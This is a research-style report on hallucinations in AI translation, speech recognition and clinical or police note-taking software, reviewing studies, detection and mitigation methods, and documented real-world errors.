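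The pilot supports an OOD explanation because the models and the language stayed the same while the subject changed. But technical vocabulary is also harder to translate. In three cases, the larger model made a reasonable attempt at a term with no official Irish translation, as a human translator might have done.

The instructions may also have encouraged the models to invent words. Whenever a model left a word in English, the researchers told it to translate the text again and include that word. Leaving "nacelle" (the housing at the top of a wind turbine) in English might have been more useful than guessing. The study shows that models can invent convincing words, but its rates of invention come from three texts that the researchers chose to provoke it.

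### Detecting a bad translation

Software can look for bad translations without a human reference, but the common methods are weakest where hallucination is most frequent.

A developer can start with log P(y | x), the log-probability that the model gave its own output. A low value suggests that the model was unsure. Guerreiro and colleagues found this the best overall signal of hallucination among those they tested on German-to-English translations. It can fail for a rare language because a common English sentence has a high probability even if the model ignored the source. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes this problem in translation from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Developers can't use the signal when a commercial service returns only the translated text.

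Another approach compares the meaning of the source with that of the output. LaBSE, a widely used model, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the software measures the angle between the two lists, which should be small when the meanings are similar. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE could not reliably catch small additions such as "North Korea's", because nearly all of the meaning was unchanged. The method also requires a model that works well in the source language, and for a language with little text online, the detector may perform as poorly as the translation system.

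A quality estimation model learns from human ratings to predict how good a translation is, given only the source and the output. Language Weaver's estimator, trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs, missed some fluent text that translations had added to the source. For rare languages, human ratings are hard to get. COMET, a family of models for scoring translations, supported only nine of the 19 priority languages in Bansal and colleagues' test, and did not support Dinka, Kanuri or Nigerian Fulfulde. Earlier work that the team cites found that COMET also performs poorly on biomedical text.

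Obeysekara and Jayatilleke built a translation error detector specifically for Sinhala. They introduced errors into correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, or having a model rewrite the sentence. They then trained a classifier to mark the wrong words. It separated correct from corrupted sentences with an AUROC of 0.970. When they shuffled or removed the Sinhala sources, the AUROC fell to chance, so the detector was using the source and not just detecting odd English.

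Real hallucinations may differ from these artificial errors, as Guerreiro and colleagues have argued, so the detector may do worse in practice. It can also flag a harmless paraphrase as an error, because the training labels sometimes marked "stated" as wrong where the reference had "said". Building it required thousands of clean sentence pairs and a model pretrained on some Sinhala, both of which are hard to find for a language like Dinka.

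LLMs can also detect hallucinations in translations. Gogoulou and colleagues showed several LLMs a source sentence and two translations, and asked which translation contained a hallucination. In three of four translation directions, the best LLM beat a simpler model that checks whether one sentence implies another. But the test covered only English paired with French and German. The researchers also told the LLMs that one translation was wrong, which a real user would not know. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, confirms that researchers build and test most hallucination detectors on widely used languages. The general OOD detectors described later in this report do not remove the need for data in the rare language.

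### Training models to prefer faithful translations

Developers can also use a detector during training so that the system hallucinates less often. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, tried this on ALMA-7B-R, an LLM specialised in translation. They had it translate millions of English news sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and used the quality estimator BLASER 2.0-QE to detect hallucinations. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

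For each bad translation, the same model generated 40 alternatives, and LaBSE picked the one closest in meaning to the source. The team kept the pair if the alternative passed the detector. In a slightly simplified form, training then minimised this loss:

loss = −log P(y_good | x) − log σ(β · log [P(y_good | x) / P(y_bad | x)])

The first term makes the good translation more likely. The second widens the gap in likelihood between the good and bad translations. Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The bad examples come from the model itself, so it learns from its own mistakes, which it doesn't do in ordinary training on correct text.

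On 500,000 new English sentences per language, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, or from about one sentence in 800 to one in 20,000. Mixing in examples of generally good and bad translations kept overall quality almost unchanged. Both terms of the loss mattered. Training with only the first term gave a rate of 0.078%, while training with only the second raised the rate to 3.556%, almost entirely because of Russian. The model can satisfy the second term by making the bad translation very unlikely, even if the good one does not become likely.

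The 96% reduction depends partly on how the team counted hallucinations. The same detector chose the training examples and measured the result. With a lower threshold, which also catches less obvious errors, the rate fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a reduction of about 75%. A separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement, which is relevant because such repetition made up 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language.

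The method also reduced hallucination by 89% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not part of the special training. But these languages are not rare, and the base model already translated into them well. For Dinka, all 40 alternatives might be wrong, and there may be no reliable detector to choose between them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only for languages that the detector supports. The approach is a promising way to remove occasional hallucinations from a good system's output, but there is no evidence yet that it can fix a system that translates a language poorly.

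### Police, asylum courts and hospitals

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software mistranslated his post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic beside a photograph of himself with a bulldozer, and the software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and police released him after several hours. Arabic is a major language, but a colloquial greeting may have been less familiar to the system than formal text. Facebook did not publish enough detail to show whether this caused the error.

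Small errors can matter as much as large ones in asylum cases, where officials compare several accounts of the same events. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes how an American court rejected a Pashto speaker's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had described going through an event alone, but translation software had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. Some languages make such errors more likely. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke note that spoken Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so the software has to supply one in English. It is not known whether a missing subject caused the error in the Pashto statement.

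Tests of hospital instructions provide better evidence because they use the same phrases in several languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to judge translations of 20 common phrases.

| Language | Translations that kept the overall meaning |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
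| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. The lower scores for Farsi and Armenian are consistent with systems doing worse in languages with less training text. But Tagalog translations scored higher than Chinese ones, even though Chinese has far more text online, so the amount of data can't explain all the differences. Different people judged each language, and some may have been stricter.

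LLMs show a similar pattern. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster et al., 2024) found that both systems came close to professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but did worse in Haitian Creole. Both hospital studies used systems that are now old, but Bansal and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that the gap between languages remains, even though many more languages now have some support.

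American law already requires human review of some machine translations. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a rule issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in May 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
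- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least one of these conditions.

The requirement was still in force at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions but left the translation requirement in place. President Trump had revoked an older executive order on language access in March, but that did not repeal the regulation. The department could still change the requirement through a new rule.

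Hospitals will find the requirement hardest to meet for the languages that software translates least reliably. Bansal and colleagues report that it was hard to find translators and reviewers for many of the rarer languages in TICO-19. Even a qualified reviewer can miss an error that reads fluently, especially when short of time.

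## Speech recognition with silence, noise and unfamiliar voices

Speech recognisers can hallucinate too. A long pause or the hum of an engine can be enough to make Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, write a sentence that nobody said. Much of the research concerns Whisper because anyone can download the model and test it. It is also widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, puts downloads of one version, large-v3, at about 4.6 million a month.

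### Why Whisper writes during silence

Many of the transcripts for Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio were poor. Radford and colleagues used software to remove transcripts in the wrong language and those that seemed to come from another speech recogniser, such as text entirely in capitals. They then trained a first model and inspected the sources on which it made the most errors. Many transcripts from these sources covered only part of the audio or were poorly aligned with it. They removed the worst sources, but a collection this large probably still contains captions paired with music or silence.

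If many of a transcription model's training videos end with music while the caption reads "Thanks for watching", the model can learn to write those words when the input is music. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch between sound and text as a cause of hallucination.

Whisper's training data included some segments without speech, labelled with a special no-speech marker. But the decoder that computes the probability of this marker also writes the transcript. Like a translation decoder, it acts partly as a language model, so it can write a common sentence that nothing in the audio supports. Whisper can also use its transcript of the previous segment as context, so one invented sentence may lead to another.

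The standard software tries to catch these cases with two thresholds. It discards a segment's text if:

P(no speech) > 0.6 and average log-probability of the tokens < −1

An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Suppose Whisper assigns a stretch of music a no-speech probability of 0.8 but transcribes it as "Thanks for watching" with a typical token probability of 0.6. The average log-probability is −0.51, which is above the −1 cutoff, so the invented text stays in the transcript. Aparin and colleagues note that hallucinated text often has a low no-speech probability as well, so it passes both tests.

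### What the word error rate hides

Developers usually judge recognisers by word error rate (WER), which gives every word the same weight. Suppose a doctor says "the patient has no pain", which is five words:

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the patient has pain" | 1 deletion | 20% | Reverses the meaning |
| "um the patient has no no pain" | 2 insertions | 40% | None |

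The dangerous transcript has half the WER of the harmless one.

Formatting differences can also raise WER. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and punctuation before comparing transcripts, which cut the WER on several datasets by up to half. Some harmless differences still remain. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports that WERs on air traffic control recordings were misleadingly high because models wrote "23" where the reference had "two three".

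WER is undefined for a silent recording because its formula would divide by zero, the number of words spoken. Researchers instead report a hallucination rate, usually the share of recordings without speech for which a system produces text.

### Interviews with people who have aphasia

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations in transcripts of recorded interviews with 437 people in the United States. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

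The researchers ran every segment through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of all segments. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any hallucination that came out the same both times.

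Over the two runs, the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a website address.

Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one case, a speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

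An average WER would hardly reveal the problem. The segments averaged about 14 words, so if each hallucination added ten words, the overall WER would rise by only about one percentage point.

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from a control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics (1.8% against 1.1%). They suspected that pauses caused the gap, since 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

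Pauses seem to explain only part of the gap. In the team's statistical model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 1.3. Among segments with the same silent share and number of words, aphasia multiplies the odds by a further 1.4, although that estimate could be due to chance. Hallucinations also occur with unimpaired speech, since 95 of the 187 segments came from the control group.

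The paper gives the dates of the tests but no version number for the model. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Random variation between runs cannot explain the fall, since 83% of the original transcripts of these segments contained hallucinations. They think an update in late November caused it. They also tested 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new hallucination.

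Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments, in tests that ended in January 2024. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, and another service might fail on different ones. Even two versions of Whisper can fail on different recordings. Zolkepli collected recordings that made large-v3 repeat itself, and only 17.2% of them also caused repetition in turbo, a version with a smaller decoder.

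### Sounds without speech

Later studies have mostly tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings that contain no speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any words the model writes are invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) used 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, background noise and silence. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

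Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs. Others credited the subtitles to an online community. This suggests that captions from online videos are a major source of the invented text.

The length of a recording also affected how often Whisper hallucinated. When the team cut or extended 200 files to a set length, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

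In another experiment, the researchers took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 11.9% of transcripts when they added ten seconds of sound and in 44.5% when they added thirty. Because the speech had not changed, this experiment gives stronger evidence that non-speech audio causes hallucinations than the aphasia study does. Part of the increase may occur because Whisper has to split recordings longer than 30 seconds.

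Hallucination rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Three teams tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds:

- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output at all and reported 99.97%.
- Aparin and colleagues counted recordings that Whisper's two thresholds failed to reject and reported 95.98%.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, counted text that remained after no-speech filtering and reported 76.08%.

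A model's measured failure rate can depend on whether a full stop counts as output. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 recordings of an empty room's background sound and found that it produced some output for all of them, but wrote words for 61.9%.

Wang and colleagues also tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that matches each short slice of sound to a piece of text or a blank. It produced text for only 13.5% of the UrbanSound8K recordings. This supports the view that Whisper's decoder causes much of the problem, although the two systems also had different training data.

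Ordinary speech collections can make hallucination look rare because their creators have cut out the silence. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words transcribed where a separate detector found no speech. In AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio, 54.7% of clips had one of these problems. In GigaSpeech, which also uses YouTube but cuts the clips to speech, the figure was 0.41%.

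### Accents, languages and noise

Speech recognisers had trouble with unfamiliar voices before Whisper existed. A 2020 study led by Koenecke found that commercial speech services performed worse on African American English. The 2024 study included too few African American participants, 27 of 437, to show whether hallucinations are also more common for them. Their estimated odds of a hallucination were close to those of white speakers, but the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of white speakers' odds to twice as high.

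Atwany and colleagues tested 20 speech models on up to 1,000 examples from each of several collections. They used the LLM GPT-4o mini to judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. The table gives the WER, followed by the share of transcripts with hallucinations.

| Model | Audiobooks | Accented English | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2% / 0.3% | 3.4% / 2.5% | 19.2% / 4.5% |
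| HuBERT (fine-tuned on audiobooks) | 2.2% / 0.1% | 23.4% / 7.1% | 32.2% / 12.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.0% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 7.0% | 25.5% / 22.8% |
| Whisper tiny | 7.6% / 1.7% | 54.7% / 50.6% | 32.8% / 16.8% |

Whisper large-v3 and HuBERT did equally well on audiobooks, but HuBERT's WER on accented English was 20 points higher. As in the earlier comparison with wav2vec 2.0, narrow training probably explains at least part of the gap, which would make this an OOD failure. On the medical conversations, WER was again not enough to judge the models, because Qwen2-Audio had a lower WER than HuBERT but hallucinated almost twice as often.

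The team also measured how far each collection was from LibriSpeech, the audiobooks in the table. They ran both through a neural network with L layers and compared the average internal values at each layer:

shift = (1/L) · Σ over layers of ‖average for audiobooks − average for new collection‖²

The further a collection was from the audiobooks, the more the models tended to hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation with word error rate (WER) was slightly weaker.

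This does not show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The formula measures distance from LibriSpeech, not from each model's training data, and Whisper was trained on a much wider range of speech. Recordings that differ most from audiobooks, such as crowded meetings, may also be the hardest to transcribe. The hallucination counts are uncertain too. On a sample of poor transcripts, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time.

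Moderate noise had little effect on the best model. On a noisy version of the audiobooks, large-v3's WER rose from 2.2% to 2.6%, while the tiny model's rose from 7.6% to 10.8%. But Atwany and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Whisper hallucinated considerably more when the noise was louder than the speaker.

Differences between languages are much larger. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 20 recordings in each of 58 languages and measured the character error rate, which works like WER but counts characters instead of words. The rate was about 1% in Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 144% in Somali and 181% in Amharic. A rate above 100% means the transcript had more errors than the reference had characters. Differences in the amount of training data are the most likely reason for the gap.

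### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy has to reduce hallucinations while preserving real speech, because a system could avoid hallucinating by never writing anything. The table shows results for large-v3 before and after each remedy. The baselines differ because the teams used different recordings, software and definitions, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Speech-free recordings that gave text | WER, clear audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks |
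|---|---|---|---|
| Silence removal (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.1% → 2.7% | 5.9% → 4.7% |
| Decoder projection (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.1% → 6.2% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Retrained attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Retraining with spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% | Not tested |
| Steering in one layer (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% → 29.0% | 2.1% → 2.4% | 4.0% → 4.9% |
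| Steering in two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.1% → 3.7% | 4.0% → 7.6% |

A voice activity detector is a separate model that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that the software can send only those parts to Whisper. In the table, this removed most hallucinations and even improved the transcripts of audiobooks. It also helped in Barański and colleagues' test on speech with added sounds, though how much depended on the detector. Without one, the WER was 104.8%, because Whisper inserted so many words that nobody had said. SileroVAD reduced the WER to 8.0%, but WebRTC only reduced it to 68.3%.

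These results make silence removal the best first step, provided the detector is good. But audiobook narrators speak clearly, so tests on their recordings don't show how often a detector would delete a weak or hesitant voice. Detectors also let some noise through. Wang and colleagues report that a recent version of SileroVAD correctly classified only 61% of recordings in one collection of environmental sounds.

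*Filtering known phrases.* Software can also delete commonly invented phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that Whisper had invented at least five times and that are rare in ordinary English. They left out "thank you", the most frequent invention, because people often say it. Removing the listed phrases and repetitions cut the word error rate in their test from 104.8% to 17.1%. Combining this with SileroVAD cut it to 6.5%, lower than either method alone.

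Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had much less success with their own phrase list, which reduced the average hallucination rate only from 47.2% to 44.1%. The difference may be due to repetitions, which occurred in about 70% of the hallucinations in Barański and colleagues' test and are easy to remove without a list. A phrase list can also delete real speech, such as a video presenter's closing "thanks for watching". Applying the list only where a detector has found no voice is safer.

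*Retraining the responsible attention heads.* Some companies run Whisper on general-purpose software that lacks Whisper's no-speech threshold, so changing the model itself can help. Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the decoder that caused most hallucinations by switching off attention heads, first one at a time and then in combination. Each decoder layer has 20 of these heads, which control how much each earlier token affects the next one. Switching off three of the 20 cut the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the WER on clear audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%.

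They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, hallucinated less and lost almost no accuracy on audiobooks. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way reduced hallucination to 0.01% but raised the WER to 100%, which made the model useless for speech.

Wang and colleagues looked for side effects only on English audiobooks, which may miss other kinds of damage. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data. This version wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it was based on. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, the Malay version transcribed only 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original model. The specialised Malay training may have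 caused some of this loss, since the phrases were in 83 languages.

Zolkepli, of the Malaysian company Scicom, therefore trained Whisper large-v3 on both non-speech audio with empty transcripts and synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Adding the phrases reduced invented words on real speech-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

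His preferred model, shown in the table, recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8% for the original. A model trained with the same settings but without spoken phrases invented words on only 15.0% of speech-free recordings, but it recovered just 51.1% of the phrases. The gain in recognition may be smaller with real speakers, because the test used the same kind of synthetic speech as the training. Transcription in other languages got worse, with the average character error rate rising from 30.5% to 39.8%.

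Another way to reduce Whisper's hallucinations without retraining is to change its internal values while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal values when non-speech sounds produced text and when they didn't. They found the four directions that best separated the two groups and removed the part of the decoder's values that lay along them. To protect real speech, they did this only when Whisper's first attempt gave a no-speech probability of at least 5%. The method left slightly fewer hallucinations than silence removal, but it wrongly rejected 2.9% of the clear audiobook segments, while silence removal rejected none.

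Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the encoder's values into 10,240 features, of which only 50 are active at a time. A simple classifier identified the features most closely linked to hallucination, and the researchers shifted ten of them in each chosen layer:

new features = old features + α · s · typical feature size

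Here α sets the strength of the change. For each of the ten chosen features, s is +1 or −1, whichever pushes the feature away from hallucination, and s is 0 for the rest. The autoencoder then converts the features back into encoder values.

Steering two layers cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, the lowest the team reported for that model on the full test set. However, the WER on the harder audiobooks nearly doubled, although the abstract describes the loss of accuracy on speech as small. Steering only the last layer seems a better choice, because it reduced hallucination almost as much with much less loss of accuracy on English speech.

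Neither setting is suitable for Chinese. On one set of Chinese recordings, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9% with one layer and to 59.9% with two. Aparin and colleagues think the autoencoder, which is used to reduce hallucination on unfamiliar sounds, raised the error rate partly because it had not been trained on Chinese speech.

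## AI note-taking in clinics and police work

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, so speech recognition mistakes can end up in a patient's medical record. British officials call AI scribes ambient voice technology. Some police forces use similar software to draft reports from body-camera recordings.

### From recording to note

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the usual design, which has two stages. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript and labels who said what. An LLM then turns the transcript into a structured note, typically with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan:

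transcript = recogniser(recording)

note = LLM(instructions, template, transcript)

In this design the LLM never receives the recording, so it can't check a doubtful word against the audio. It also rewrites the transcript in tidy clinical prose, which can remove the awkward wording that might have alerted a reader to a mistake.

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who says that a patch of skin looks red and tender, "but I don't see that larger circular rash". With noise in the background, the recogniser drops the word "don't". The word "but" now makes little sense, which hints that something is missing, but the note records a circular rash without that hint. In another example, a patient who could climb "three or four flights of stairs" before getting breathless was recorded as managing only "three or four steps".

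The LLM can also make its own mistakes. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* cites Kernberg and colleagues' comparison of LLM-written notes, in which most errors were omissions, followed by invented additions and factual inaccuracies. As with speech recognisers, error rates depend on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears* mentions studies with hallucination rates of only 1% to 3%, but some of these count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors in notes from three scribes already in use. It reviewed candidate errors under four standards and separately estimated how many distinct errors its 618 findings represent.

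Early concern focused on the first stage, transcription. In October 2024, an Associated Press investigation reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Nabla scribe based on OpenAI's Whisper, although OpenAI had warned against using it in high-risk settings. Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so nobody could check a suspicious passage against what the patient had said. The investigation showed that hospitals relied on a speech recogniser known to invent text, but it did not show how often that text reached medical records.

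### Ontario's procurement test

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes a test of AI scribes by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. Every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved had made errors.

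| Error in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Key mental-health details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some notes stated "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

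These errors had little effect on the outcome because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum score for accuracy. A bidder could have scored zero for accuracy, security controls and bias controls and still reached 437 points.

Two recordings are enough to show that errors were common across products, but too few to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary consultations. The results may also be too favourable, because vendors produced the notes offline with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

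Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred in testing and that "that's not actually in operational use with doctors", according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, pointed out that about 5,000 doctors in the province use scribes. Officials also say they have received no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*.

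The errors arose in testing, as Crawford says, but the province tested these products to approve them for doctors, so similar errors seem likely in practice unless the vendors have since fixed them. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to notice an error and connect it to the AI scribe before reporting it.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care in a smaller test, with more favourable results. All six left out words and none was consistently free of errors, but the evaluators rated every product's transcripts and notes as good or excellent. They found no errors in names or numbers, whereas wrong drugs were recorded in Ontario.

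### Errors that patients found

Errors have also reached patients in England. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, published on 16 July 2026 by Healthwatch, the national patient watchdog, draws on 44 stories that members of the public chose to send in. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary and had it corrected, but staff called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, said the notes did not match what they had meant to say. A third found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

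*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further Healthwatch cases that the Guardian reported on 31 August. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", so the patient's record showed nerve damage. Another scribe recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

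The cases show that clinicians can miss serious errors, but they don't show how often this happens, because people who had a bad experience may be more likely to send in a story. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Clinicians' notes also have gaps, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care records.

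### Are these out-of-distribution failures?

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether most of these errors came from unfamiliar inputs. Vendors rarely disclose their training data, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that independent evaluators therefore have to judge a scribe by its output. The recordings in Ontario and England also seem to have been of fairly ordinary consultations, which the products are meant to handle.

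Unfamiliar words seem a more plausible cause for a few of the errors. "Null demyelination" is an unusual way to say "no demyelination", so a speech recogniser might have dropped "null". The drug that 12 scribes got wrong may have had a rare name. But the LLM could equally have dropped "null" while shortening the text, and common drug names can sound alike. To find the cause, researchers need to change one feature of a consultation and keep the rest the same.

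Jiang and colleagues added background noise at several volumes to 272 simulated consultations in English. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and Qwen3, an LLM from Alibaba, turned the transcript into a structured note. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with a list of facts that physicians had checked. The researchers counted a note as unsafe if it contained at least one high-risk error.

Mild office, cafeteria or traffic noise, about one-thirtieth as powerful as the speech, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points, from 16.5% to 17.3%. But the share of unsafe notes doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. In the loudest noise, the word error rate was 20.6% and 40.4% of notes were unsafe.

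Since the conversations were identical, the noise must have caused the increase. The increase isn't necessarily an OOD failure, because noise also makes speech harder for people to follow, and Whisper's training data included many kinds of recording. Even with clean recordings, about one in seven notes was unsafe. The researchers assembled the system they tested, so a commercial scribe might do better or worse.

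To reduce unsafe notes, the team also required the LLM to support each safety-critical fact with a quotation from the transcript. Software deleted any quotation that did not match exactly, then removed any fact left without one. In the loudest background noise, this cut the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5%. The method can remove facts that the LLM invented, but if the speech recogniser has dropped "don't", the false quotation will still match the transcript.

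In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter, using a script with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two commercial AI scribes wrote notes from recordings that included both the original words and the faulty interpretation. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12.

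Across the two scribes, the interpreter's mistakes reached the notes in 18 of 20 cases when the interpreter misreported the patient's Spanish, but in only 5 of 20 when the interpreter misreported the clinician's English. The scribes may have learned more from English than from Spanish, or they may have given more weight to the clinician than to the patient. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the clinician always spoke English and the patient always spoke Spanish. Repeating it with a Spanish-speaking clinician and an English-speaking patient would help separate them.

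One scribe did note some symptoms that the patient had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out, so it could use at least some of the Spanish. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the recogniser had failed to transcribe the Spanish or the LLM had ignored it.

*Accents.* Accents probably cause some failures on unfamiliar inputs, because narrowly trained speech recognisers did much worse on accented English in the tests described earlier. Supply Ontario could have gathered evidence on this during its procurement, but it asked vendors only to describe how they controlled bias, not to provide test results. A useful test would have actors read the same script in several accents. Testers would keep both the transcript and the note from each reading, to show whether the transcription or the note-writing failed.

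The intensive-care study found that customised scribes could produce notes similar in quality to those of outpatient scribes, but it did not test the same scribe on matched conversations from different specialties. Researchers quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* call for more work on scribes used in countries with different health systems from the one where they were built.

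### Police reports

Software that drafts police reports has a similar problem with background sound. In late 2025, FOX 13, a television station in Salt Lake City, described an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and a police sergeant told the station that the software had picked up its dialogue.

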